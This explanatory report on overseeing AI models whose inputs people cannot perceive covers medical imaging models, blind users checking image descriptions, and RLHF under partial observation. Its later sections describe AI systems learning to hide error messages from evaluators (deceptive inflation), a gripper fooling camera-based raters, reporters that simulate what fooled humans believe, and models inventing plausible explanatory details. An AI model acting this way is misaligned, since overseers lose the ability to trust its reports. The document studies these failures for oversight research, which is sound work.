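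Lee, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Friendly Machine Learning*, trained a network called SinoNet to detect bleeding in the brain from sinograms. It reached an AUROC of 0.918, against 0.898 for a standard network that used CT images. With contrast windowing, the image network did better, at 0.972 against 0.951. With only a ninth of the angles and about a ninth of the detector readings, SinoNet was ahead again, at 0.942 against 0.909. These sinograms also came from finished images, so the results show that a network can detect bleeding from sinograms, but not that sinograms contain additional evidence.

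In *An imageless magnetic resonance framework for fast and cost-effective decision-making*, González-Cebrián, García-Cristóbal and colleagues (2025) went further and left position out of the data. They simulated three-second scans of brain slices, some with multiple sclerosis lesions. In one version, the scanner didn't vary its magnetic field across the slice, as MRI normally does to encode position. A network still detected lesions with an AUROC of about 0.95, though the final test used slices from only two simulated brains.

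If such a system reported a lesion on the left side of the brain, an overseer could reject the location claim without reading the signal. Moving the lesion to the right would leave the signal the same, so the output can't have depended on the side. The overseer only needs to know how the scanner works, just as knowing the resizing rule was enough to reject a claim about the edge of a nodule.

### A later test can check the answer

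An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists read these traces every day, but models also use them to predict structural heart faults, such as a diseased valve. Doctors normally diagnose those with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. One such model, EchoNext, was trained on more than a million ECGs paired with echocardiograms. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease* reports that it achieved an AUROC of 0.852.

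The echocardiogram can show whether the model's answer was correct even if nobody knows how the model read the trace, provided the scan comes soon enough. Isleyen and Bulut (2026), in *The ECG–echocardiography interval in EchoNext-Mini validation*, comment on a 45,878-patient test that accepted scans up to a year after the ECG. Half of the patients had the scan within two days and three quarters within 15 days. But a scan done many months later may show disease that wasn't there when the model gave its answer, or a heart that treatment has since changed.

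If a hospital scans only the patients the model flags, the scans can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools*, a review of such systems, reports that a similar model called rECHOmmend caught 90% of cases at a setting where 42% of its alarms were right. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease and these rates hold, the model flags about 214 patients, of whom 90 are ill. Scans correct the 124 false alarms, but the ten ill patients the model cleared are never scanned. To find out how many cases the model misses, the hospital has to scan a sample of the patients the model did not flag.

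The echocardiogram also can't show why the model was right. EchoNext uses the patient's age and sex as well as the ECG, so if an echocardiogram confirms valve disease in an 85-year-old, the model may have relied largely on age. Changing the age in the input while keeping the ECG the same would measure how much the prediction depends on age, and a cardiologist could understand the result without seeing any pattern in the ECG.

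### Translating the data for a person

Developers can also turn unreadable data into something a person can perceive, but the translation may add or remove evidence. In the example of the row of four pixels, if a faster scan takes only the first and third measurements, they are 12 and 4 whether the bright spot is in the first pixel or the third. If the software sets the missing measurements to zero, the picture has brightnesses of 4, 2, 4 and 2, which shows two faint spots instead of one bright one. If the software assumes there is only one spot, it draws a single sharp spot, but the measurements don't determine which of the two pixels it belongs in. The sharp picture looks more convincing, but it is wrong half the time when both positions are equally likely.

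The same two numbers can be enough for a diagnosis. If every row is either uniform or has one bright spot, a row that gives 12 and 4 must have a spot, because a uniform row with the same total would give 12 and 0. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that reconstruction can be skipped because a diagnosis requires far less information than a full image. The model's answer can therefore be well supported even though the picture an overseer would use to check it is partly guesswork.

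Faster MRI depends on assumptions of this kind. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur et al., 2025) describes how older methods use handwritten assumptions, while newer ones also learn them from data. If a patient's anatomy is unusual, a learned assumption could fill a gap with typical anatomy, and the overseer could not tell the filled part from the measured part.

Zhang and colleagues also turned their model's internal features back into heart images. These were almost as close to the originals as images from a specialised reconstruction method (38.18 against 38.30 decibels on a standard scale). So the features contain enough information for a network already trained on hearts to draw one. The images don't show which features the diagnosis depended on.

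False colour can make phase visible, but a poor choice of colours shows features that aren't in the data. Phase is an angle, so −179° and 179° are only 2° apart. On a scale from black at −180° to white at 180°, one would look almost black and the other almost white, and the overseer would see a sharp edge where the phase barely changes. A colour scale that starts and ends with the same colour avoids this.

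Translation into sound can also lose evidence. Playing a recording ten times more slowly lowers a 25 kHz ultrasonic tone to an audible 2.5 kHz. It also lowers a 100 Hz hum to 10 Hz, which people can't hear, and stretches a one-second command to ten seconds. A listener would learn that the recording contained an ultrasonic signal but might not recognise what it was.

Generated comparison images show how a picture might look if it had a different label. A person can see every change, such as those to the lungs and the letters in DeGrave and colleagues' COVID-19 X-rays, but needs an intervention test to find out how much each one affects the classifier's output.

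### Could people learn to see the feature?

People can see some inputs without knowing what to look for in them. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a network trained on 84,743 photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It identified the patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.93, although clinicians knew of no visible difference between male and female retinas. *Evolution of Oculomics*, a 2026 review of disease detection from the eye, also lists sex among the things that models can infer from a retinal scan and experts can't. People can easily check the answer against the patient's recorded sex, but the model's reasoning is hidden from them.

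On photographs from another hospital, the network was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease at the fovea, the small area responsible for the sharpest vision. This gap suggests that the network may rely on the fovea. But patients with diseased eyes may also be older or have blurrier photographs, which could also explain the gap, so this is weaker evidence than an intervention test.

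To turn the clue into something people can check, researchers would have to name a visible property of the fovea, confirm on new photographs that it differs between men and women, and teach people to recognise it. If those people could then identify sex better than chance in photographs they had never seen, the property would be a real sign of sex that humans can perceive. The network might still be using a different sign that occurs in the same eyes. To find out, researchers would have to alter the property in the photographs and measure how the network's output changed.

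### How blind people check a description

Blind people's use of AI image descriptions provides direct evidence of how well people can oversee a model without perceiving its input. For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 people, nearly all of them totally blind, who regularly used apps such as Seeing AI and Be My AI. The participants had developed four main ways of checking the descriptions.

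Many interviewees tried an app on things they already knew. One photographed a bar they visited often, and the app listed brands that the bar didn't sell. Tests like this teach users what kinds of mistakes to expect, so they can correct some without checking further. Several interviewees knew that text recognition confuses "m" with "rn", and one automatically read "dot corn" as "dot com".

People can use touch and hearing to check an answer without relying on the photograph. An app described one item as possibly an ice pop or an ice cream bar, but the user could feel corn on the cob through the wrapping. Another person could tell canned beans from canned corn by shaking the can. A third person rejected an app's description of a shirt as light blue because the fabric felt like their lavender shirt.

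Interviewees also asked sighted people, particularly when a mistake could be serious. One was surprised when an app described a vending machine in a school staff room, and a colleague confirmed that it was there. Finally, people compared apps or devices, but this didn't always show which answer was correct. Two apps disagreed about whether an object was a clock or a hat, and the user couldn't tell which was right or whether both were wrong.

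All four methods check the answer, not the reasoning. They also work best when the user has another way to learn the facts. Some interviewees avoided using AI to look for stains on clothes or to describe pictures because the results would have been hard to check. Plausible errors are especially hard to catch. The app Seeing AI misread "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st instead of January 10th, and nothing in the sentence sounded wrong.

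*Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar habits from interviews with six people. One scanned a product's barcode before checking whether the AI's description agreed. This is a strong test because a barcode reader and a vision-language model are unlikely to make the same mistake. Another took three or four photographs from different angles and believed the app if it said "bottle" three times. This protects against one bad photograph, but not against an object the model consistently misidentifies.

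Some of the six blamed themselves for errors, assuming that the light or the camera angle had been bad. They could be right, but without seeing the photograph they couldn't tell whether it or the app was at fault. Others liked to question the app. One described asking whether a shirt was really red and being told that it was actually maroon. The second answer isn't necessarily better, because models often change a correct answer under pressure, as the experiment with an invented medical consensus showed.

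### Trust when errors go unnoticed

*How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI answers about photographs are wrong in daily life. For two weeks in late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people used an app in which GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, described photographs and answered follow-up questions. Sighted researchers later compared the app's output with the photographs.

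The opening descriptions had no invented content in 92% of cases, but the follow-up answers were much worse. Of 549 questions that the photograph could answer, the app got 22% wholly or partly wrong and declined to answer another 11%. On questions about text and graphics, the most common kind, 35% of the answers contained false information. Many of these errors were small and plausible, such as a dose of 200 mg instead of 100 mg or the wrong cooking time.

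Participants nevertheless gave the app's information an average trust rating of 3.76 out of 5. Only 26 of the 446 complete diary entries had one of the two lowest ratings. These typically came from people who could check the answer immediately by acting on it or asking someone. For example, the app reported no blue mould on a piece of cheese, but a nearby friend could see some. Users who could not check in this way had little reason to lower their rating, so trust reflected only the errors that people discovered.

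The error rates are for one model from 2024, and newer models may do better. But the difficulty would remain even with fewer errors, because users would see mistakes less often and might check less, and any remaining wrong dose would sound just as plausible.

### Comparing nine descriptions

Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) built a tool based on the habit of comparing apps, described in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*. It has GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro each describe the same image three times. Gemini 2.5 Pro then breaks the nine descriptions into single facts and combines them into one text, in which a table might have "a marble or glass or wood top". It also summarizes where the descriptions agree, where they disagree, and what only some of them mention.

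Fifteen blind and low-vision people tried it on nine images that the team had chosen to be difficult, including blurred photographs, complicated charts and images that raised questions of taste. For each image, a participant got either a single description, a list of all nine descriptions, or the combined text and summary. They had up to four minutes to point out anything unreliable, meaning wrong statements, speculation unsupported by the image, or opinions. The researchers then looked at the images to judge whether the participants were right.

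| Claims that participants flagged | Single description | List of nine | Combined text and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| Speculative | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| Opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Flagged by mistake | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Irrelevant comment | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 101 | 118 |
| Average reliability rating (out of 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

Participants flagged 4.9 times as many claims with the combined text and summary as with a single description. The increase over a single description was statistically significant for both the list and the combined version, but the number of flags didn't clearly differ between those two. Participants were still selective in what they flagged. Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 78% of their flags were right with a single description, 80% with the list and 88% with the combined version.

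Nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and therefore more errors to find, so the figure of 4.9 doesn't mean that people became almost five times better at checking a given description. The counts also don't measure what share of the errors people missed. A stricter experiment would have everyone judge the same description and let only some of them consult the other eight.

Still, people judged claims very differently when they had several descriptions instead of one. With a single description, they mostly objected to missing detail, and sometimes to hedging. One participant considered a description of a chart very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", though that chart's descriptions had some of the highest numbers of factual errors. With several descriptions, people based about 95% of their flags on inconsistencies.

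Inconsistency is an imperfect sign of error. One participant flagged a correct statement about Romania on a map because only some of the models had mentioned it. The map contained a lot of information, and each description covered a different part. Users also depend on Gemini 2.5 Pro to preserve disagreements when it combines the descriptions. If it merged two conflicting facts into one, nobody who read only the summary could notice.

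### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If two descriptions contradict each other, at least one must be wrong. Agreement is much harder to interpret, because its strength as evidence depends on whether the models make mistakes independently.

Suppose three models answer a yes-or-no question about a photograph, and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 0.8³ = 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.2³ = 0.8%. When they agree, the answer is right with a probability of

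0.512 / (0.512 + 0.008) ≈ 98%.

Now suppose that one photograph in ten misleads all three models, perhaps because glare hides part of a label. On the rest, each is wrong one time in nine, independently, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. All three are right in 0.9 × (8/9)³ = 63.2% of cases and wrong in 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ = 10.1%. Agreement now means a probability of only

0.632 / (0.632 + 0.101) ≈ 86%.

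The user would hear the same unanimous answer in both situations. If the models shared all their errors, agreement would add nothing and the probability would stay at 80%. Asking the same model three times is likely to produce more shared errors than asking three different models.

Photographs taken by blind people often have faults that could cause several models to get the same picture wrong. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 1,859 photographs of household products taken by blind people. The best model, GPT-4.1, was 98% accurate on pictures without quality problems, 75% on pictures with blur, bad framing, rotation or similar faults, and 69% on pictures with several faults. The paper includes six photographs of products that a sighted person can recognise but none of the four models fully recognised. These failures were clearly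 not independent, although the models may have given different wrong names, and comparing their answers would then still have warned the user.

Comparing descriptions of the same photograph exposes errors better than it confirms answers. A user who hears three different doses for a medicine knows to ask someone. Hearing the same dose three times gives some reassurance, but a barcode or a pharmacist would provide better evidence because neither depends on the photograph.

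### A map under the finger

Another approach is to give the person and the model a source that both can use. Liu, Dua and colleagues (2026), in *I didn't know how to read a map, but now I can*, built a map that blind people can explore on a laptop's trackpad. A hum gets louder as the finger approaches a place, and the trackpad vibrates when the finger reaches it. The user can also ask questions aloud to an AI agent, which receives the same map data and the finger's position.

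If the agent answers that a theatre is north-east of the library, the user can move a finger in that direction and feel whether it is there. Before the user study, the team scored the agent's answers to 393 questions, and 83% matched the map. The agent was most accurate on whether a place was on the map (98%) and on direction and distance from the finger (at least 95%), which users can also check by touch. In the study, 14 blind and low-vision people explored places that mattered to them, and some checked spoken directions this way.

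Users can feel a location on the map through the trackpad, but they can't use it to confirm everything the agent adds from a web search, such as what a building is for. The map also covers only about 400 metres around the chosen place and shows smaller places only in later stages, so a user who finds nothing under the finger may need to move to the next stage before rejecting the agent's answer. If the theatre has closed since someone last updated the map data, the user will still feel it where the agent says it is and won't discover the error.

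## What happens when a model is trained on the approval of people who see less than it does?

If a developer had trained GPT-4o on the trust ratings it received from blind and low-vision users, training would have rewarded both its correct answers and the errors those users hadn't discovered. Developers do train models on people's judgements, so whatever the judges can't see can shape how a model behaves.

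Models are usually trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators look at two samples of a model's behaviour and choose the better one. Software then fits a reward model, which scores samples to predict the evaluators' choices, and training adjusts the original model so that its behaviour scores higher. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used this method to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. People judged less than 1% of the behaviour, and the reward model scored the rest.

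### The gripper in front of the camera

One robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, which looked like grasping to the evaluators watching the video. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes this joint project with DeepMind, reports that the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

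Some early clips probably happened to show the gripper in line with the object. Evaluators preferred those clips, and training made that position more common, so the robot didn't need to intend to trick people. Additional evaluators watching the original video would have preferred the same clips. The white lines helped because they gave evaluators depth information that the original video lacked.

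### Scoring what seems to have happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this problem into mathematical form. Let s be everything that happened, G(s) its true value to the evaluator, and O(s) the part that the evaluator sees. The evaluator forms a belief B, which gives a probability to each sequence of events s′ that might lie behind the observation. The apparent value is the average under that belief:

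G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all s′.

When comparing two samples, the evaluator prefers s₁ to s₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(G_obs(s₁) − G_obs(s₂)))),

where a larger β means more consistent choices. Ordinary RLHF assumes that evaluators see everything, so it treats the apparent value as the true one. If the same events always produce the same observation, then even unlimited feedback leads it to maximise the average of G_obs instead of G.

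In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. The assistant has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can try to install CUDA, which lets programs run calculations on the graphics chip. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also run the installation with a command that hides error messages. A hidden failure subtracts 6 points, because the evaluator dislikes the hiding, but the log looks the same as if the assistant had stopped after installing the driver.

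The totals are therefore 11 for success, −4 for a logged failure, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping. Suppose half of all attempts succeed, and an evaluator who reads nothing about CUDA in the log thinks a hidden failure and a decision to stop are equally likely. That log then appears to be worth 0.5 × (−5) + 0.5 × 1 = −2, which is better than a logged failure. The assistant's options compare as follows:

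- Attempting with normal logging is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and appears to be worth the same.
- Attempting with hidden errors is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, but appears to be worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5.

Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. Behaviour meets their definition if it looks better to the evaluator than the best behaviour does and leads the evaluator to overestimate the result by more. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

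Now suppose only one attempt in ten succeeds, and the evaluator is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1 point. But to the evaluator, stopping appears to be worth 0.9 × (−5) + 0.1 × 1 = −4.4. A fully logged attempt is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5 and appears to be worth the same, so training selects it. The assistant learns to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure looks better than a sensible decision to stop. This is overjustification, behaviour that reduces the evaluator's underestimate but lowers the true value.

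| Assistant's behaviour | True value, 50% success | Apparent value, 50% success | True value, 10% success | Apparent value, 10% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Attempt, with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt, with errors hidden | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

More suspicion can't always fix this. When half the attempts succeed, the model has no incentive to hide errors if the evaluator is more than 5/6 (83%) sure that silence means a hidden failure. When fewer than a third succeed, stopping is best, but no level of suspicion will train the model to stop, because a hidden attempt that fails leaves the same log as stopping and one that succeeds looks much better.

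The paper proves that at least one of the two faults must occur whenever training prefers a behaviour that is truly worse than the best one. The reason is simple. Averaged over what might happen,

apparent value = true value + overestimate − underestimate.

If the chosen behaviour has a lower true value but a higher apparent value, then the overestimate has grown (deceptive inflation), the underestimate has shrunk (overjustification), or both.

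The paper's experiments used simulated evaluators that average over every possible sequence of events, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues expect real evaluators to cause problems at least as bad. They cite work on language models, including *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), as evidence that deceptive behaviour emerges when evaluators see only part of what happened or have little time. *RLHS* (2025) argues that even evaluators who can see everything now may reward a bad answer because they can't foresee its consequences.

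### When feedback reveals what people want

A developer who knows that evaluators have a limited view could try to correct for it. The software would look for the true values that would have led the evaluators, given their beliefs, to assign those scores, instead of treating the scores themselves as true values.

This works in another of the paper's examples. An assistant installs Python, worth 1 point, and can then install NumPy, a package for numerical calculations, whose installer writes to the log only when it fails. A log that mentions only Python could mean that the assistant stopped or that NumPy installed successfully. Suppose evaluators think success has a probability of 10% and score this log at 1.5 points. The software can work out what Python alone is worth by comparing logs of failed NumPy attempts with and without Python. If v is the value of installing both, then

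0.1 × v + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, so v = 6.

The correction can fail in the CUDA example because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the command that hides errors. Suppose evaluators think the two cases are equally likely and value each at 10 points. Their feedback would be exactly the same if they valued success at −10 without the command and 30 with it, since the average would still be 10. Software that inferred those values would train the assistant to hide errors, even if it had modelled the evaluators' beliefs perfectly.

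In general, two sets of values are indistinguishable if their difference D averages to zero under the evaluators' belief for every possible observation o:

Σ B(s | o) × D(s) = 0.

Adding a constant to every value also leaves the feedback unchanged, but this is harmless because the best behaviour stays the same. Feedback identifies the true values up to a constant only if no nonzero D both satisfies this equation and is a sum of rewards for the individual states in each sequence. The second requirement is why the NumPy example has a unique solution. When evaluators see everything, no such D exists.

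Lang and colleagues compared ordinary and corrected training in four simulated cases. Ordinary training chose the wrong behaviour in all four, and corrected training chose the best one in three. Corrected training failed in the CUDA example with a 50% success rate, where it still hid errors. It correctly stopped when the success rate was 10%, but the theory left the values ambiguous in both cases, and the researchers attributed the correct result to luck.

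To apply the correction, a developer has to know what evaluators believe when they see each observation. Small mistakes about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, but this is guaranteed only in cases without ambiguity. People also don't have beliefs about every possible sequence of events in a complex task.

A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), proposes a simpler remedy for some cases. During training, the reward model receives only what the evaluators saw, so it can learn, for example, what people think of visible error messages without learning to reward hidden ones. In theory, it might later generalise to full records and give a low score to an error the evaluators would have missed, but only if it treats hidden error messages like visible ones.

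The learner's own view can also be incomplete. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies agents that receive only noisy observations and argues that a reward model needs to use the history of observations, because the latest one may fit several situations.

### Asking the model about what people can't see

Evaluators might not need a better view if they could ask the model what happened and rely on its answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), examines how to train a model to give reliable answers.

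Their example is a vault with a diamond inside and an AI system that operates its defences. A part of the system called the predictor receives footage from the vault's camera and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then carries out the plan whose predicted video people like best. Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief cover the camera with a screen that shows the diamond in place, then take the real diamond. People would approve of the video, but to predict it correctly, the predictor must have represented the screen or the theft somewhere in its calculations, and this information is its latent knowledge.

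The obvious approach is to add a reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the predictor's internal state. Developers could train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would do well in that training. A direct translator reports what the predictor's internal state implies about the diamond. A human simulator answers as a person would after watching the video. The two give the same answers in the simple cases, but if the thief's screen fools people, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

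Training may even favour the human simulator. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get ten wrong. A perfect direct translator would match only the 990 correct labels, while a perfect human simulator would match all 1,000.

Christiano and colleagues think independent sensors, such as more cameras in the vault, are useful, but they expect that a sufficiently capable system could find plans that fool every sensor. They also don't want people to depend on adding sensors faster than an AI system finds ways around them. The robot gripper shows that a better view can solve a known problem, but someone first had to notice that the robot wasn't grasping anything.

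Another objection is that the report's examples are too simple. In them, the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities, whereas real neural networks are much messier. Christiano and colleagues reply that they want a training method that works in every plausible case, so a method that fails in a simple one is not good enough. ARC acknowledges that this standard may rule out methods that would work because of how real models are built. A counterexample on paper shows that a method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail.

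The report also considers better training data. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and then label the video correctly, while other people watching it would be fooled. These labels would add information and penalise a reporter that gives the answers the fooled viewers would give. But a reporter could simulate the best-informed person, and it would still fail on tampering that nobody understands.

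Penalising complicated reporters might help too, since simulating a person's whole way of thinking seems harder than looking up one fact. But if the predictor represents the world very differently from people, finding and translating that fact could be the harder task.

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and awards totalling $274,000, but gives counterexamples to all the main types of proposal. One prizewinning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly. In a series of thefts, the screen might go up faster each time until it appeared between two frames of the video. At that point a human simulator would suddenly switch from "no" to "yes", although almost nothing had changed in the vault. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its picture of the world as sentences. Adding the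 word "not" changes a sentence only slightly but reverses its meaning, so a truthful reporter's answers would also change abruptly.

### The work in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have had some success extracting hidden knowledge from language models. *Split Personality Training* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers recovered correct answers from a model's internal activations even when its output was wrong. *MechELK* (2026) reports finding latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the output was wrong or evasive. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, and found several techniques that helped an auditor guess it.

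These experiments show that a model's activations or its other answers can reveal more than its direct answer. But the researchers could tell which techniques worked because they already knew the truth. In the vault, nobody has correct labels for the cases that matter most, and a method that works on known facts could still report what people would believe about those cases rather than what is true.

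In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get better behaviour out of flawed feedback by describing the flaw to the model. Their model judged whether a user's answer to a simple addition problem was right. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point, and accepting it earned s points, with s between 0.5 and 1.5. The researchers gave the model a label for how easily the evaluator was swayed, which set s. When given a label for an evaluator who couldn't be swayed, the trained model wrongly agreed with the user 21.6% of the time, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The results varied widely, and three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree.

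The step from flawed to perfect evaluators was also smaller than it sounds, because whenever s was below 1, rejecting a wrong answer already earned more reward than accepting it. About half of the training therefore favoured the truth. Evaluators who can't detect a theft from the vault never provide such feedback.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) now tries to explain a network's behaviour from its weights, so that developers could estimate how often it would fail catastrophically without waiting for failures to appear in tests. Part of this plan, detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons, is close to the vault problem. According to ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, nobody has yet turned that idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold. In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, puts the chance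 of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%.

### Rewarding explanations that look right

People who evaluate explanations always have a partial view in Lang's sense, because even the clearest footage doesn't show what the model's output depended on.

Suppose 80% of the nodules in a set of films have irregular edges, but the model sees resized copies in which none of the edges are visible. If it always writes "the nodule has an irregular edge", it will usually match the original film. If it writes "the edge is not visible at this resolution", it will seem to have missed something obvious. Radiologists comparing the explanations with the original films will usually prefer the invented detail, so training on their approval will make such details more common and the explanations more plausible but less faithful.

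Overjustification could also occur. If evaluators suspect that a short explanation means a careless reading, a model may learn to add a long list of normal findings or recommend an unnecessary scan.

People's preferences can reward the wrong kind of explanation even without resizing. Kayser's doctors liked text explanations best, although these made errors harder to notice. A developer who trained a model on the doctors' rankings would therefore have favoured text explanations.

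Adding evaluators with the same inputs gives a more precise estimate of how good an explanation looks, but doesn't bring that estimate closer to how faithful the explanation is. A second radiologist, or an AI critic given only the film and the text, may point out a shadow that the first radiologist missed, but neither can tell whether the nodule's edge was still visible after the image was resized.

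Extra checks can correct the training signal if they supply the missing information. In the CUDA example, an evaluator who also received the hidden error messages would score every behaviour at its true value. Normal logging would score highest at a 50% success rate and stopping would score highest at 10%, whatever the evaluator had suspected before. For an image model, the saved model input and an intervention test could supply the missing information.

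Such checks take time, so Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on full information with many quicker ones based on a partial view. For explanations of resized images, the full-information evaluations should include films on which resizing removed a relevant detail. Evaluators who see only the originals can't identify these films, but software can find candidates by comparing each film with its resized copy.

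## How should an interface present an explanation when the inputs differ?

A developer who has saved the model input and run an intervention test still has to decide what to show the overseer. Amershi and colleagues wanted systems to make verification easy, but a display may help a person check one claim and not another. Even an accurate display may not change anyone's decision, so designers need to test it on people.

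### Can people predict a model from its explanations?

If an explanation conveys how a model works, people who have studied the explanation should be able to predict the model's answers to new images. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2022) tested this online with 1,150 people, 723 of whom passed the screening. Three times, each person saw five images with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to seven new ones. Most groups saw heatmaps while learning, but nobody saw them during the tests. One group's heatmaps marked eye-catching parts of the picture and had nothing to do with the model.

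The table gives the share of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests, for two of the six heatmap methods.

| Model's task | No map | Unrelated map | Grad-CAM | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky or wolf | 61.6% | 58.6% | 82.5% | 65.6% |
| Leaves of two plant families | 75.2% | 76.7% | 82.6% | 84.8% |
| Kit fox or red fox | 59.9% | 56.1% | 53.7% | 60.0% |

Grad-CAM helped people significantly with the huskies, and the plain gradient helped with the leaves. None of the six methods helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because heatmaps show where a model gets its evidence but not what the evidence is. The husky classifier relied on the background, so people could learn its rule from the location alone. The fox maps marked similar-looking areas in both species, and a mark on an ear doesn't show whether the ear's shape or its colour mattered. A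 method's score on the standard faithfulness test, which removes the marked pixels, did not predict whether it would help people.

In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) asked people with machine learning experience to predict whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's answer. The model had judged whether the picture contained a train or a bus, and the blurred patch covered 36% of the picture. People were right 56.9% of the time without heatmaps, 58.3% with Grad-CAM heatmaps and 63.3% with heatmaps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients from several noisy copies of an image. Even an artificial heatmap designed to give the answer away raised their accuracy to only 68.1%.

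None of these gains was statistically significant, but the groups were small, with margins of error of 10 to 12 points, so the experiment could have missed a useful effect. The participants' written comments suggest a possible drawback of heatmaps. Among participants who saw no maps, 83% noticed that blurring didn't change the model's negative answers, compared with only 12.5% of those who saw real heatmaps. They may have concentrated on reading each map and missed the simple pattern.

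### Showing what the model received

Showing the exact model input beside the original helps an overseer check claims about what information was available to the model. Both pictures should appear at the same physical size, with each pixel of the model input drawn as a plain square, because smoothing would add grey values that the model never received. A button that switches between the two pictures in the same position would make a missing line easier to notice. The screen should also show the measured contrast of faint details, since a model may detect differences that a person can't see.

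The clinician experiments described earlier did not isolate the effect of seeing the model input, so the argument for this option relies on how resizing changes images.

The display also needs a clear caption, because hospital software may show other reduced copies of the scan that an overseer could mistake for the model input. For example, Innolitics describes an alert tool from Aidoc that displays a compressed, low-quality preview of the scan without any marks.

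For claims about location, the software should show the heatmap in its actual grid cells, without smoothing that suggests a precise centre. It should place the grid only over the part of the film that the model received, and use a second colour for cells that lowered the score.

The evidence from user studies is indirect. Colin and colleagues compared different heatmap methods rather than smooth and blocky versions of the same map. In their husky test, the simplest maps, measured by how well they compress, helped people most, but the results for leaves were inconclusive. People may find the blocky version less attractive, but Kayser's study with doctors showed that preference is a poor guide to what helps.

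### Letting the overseer change the input

An interface can let the overseer cover or replace part of the image and run the model again. Of these options, only this one tests location, feature and absence claims directly. Im and colleagues found that even people with machine learning experience could barely predict from a heatmap what an edit would do, which supports letting overseers run the edit. But their participants chose between fixed answers and never ran an edit themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a busy radiologist would use such a tool well.

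An edited original has to go through the same preprocessing as the unedited one. Erasing a line that resizing removes completely will then leave the score unchanged, as it should.

The tool should also guard against people trying edits until one seems to matter. Suppose an irrelevant edit has a 5% chance of changing the score enough to look important. Someone who tries 20 such edits, with independent results, has a 64% chance of finding at least one that looks important (1 − 0.95²⁰). The tool should therefore list every attempt, make a matching edit elsewhere in the image, and repeat both edits with different replacement textures.

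With three textures, that takes six extra runs of the model. Software can finish them before the radiologist opens the film, then show only the result. The radiologist can then save manual edits for questions that the standard test doesn't answer.

### Labels, confidence and repeated runs

An explanation can mix claims that have passed a check with claims that nobody has tested. An interface can separate them by labeling each sentence, for example as "visible in the model input", "removing this lowered the score", or "not tested". The labels are meant to keep a true description of a shadow from making a wrong diagnosis more convincing, as it did for Kayser's doctors.

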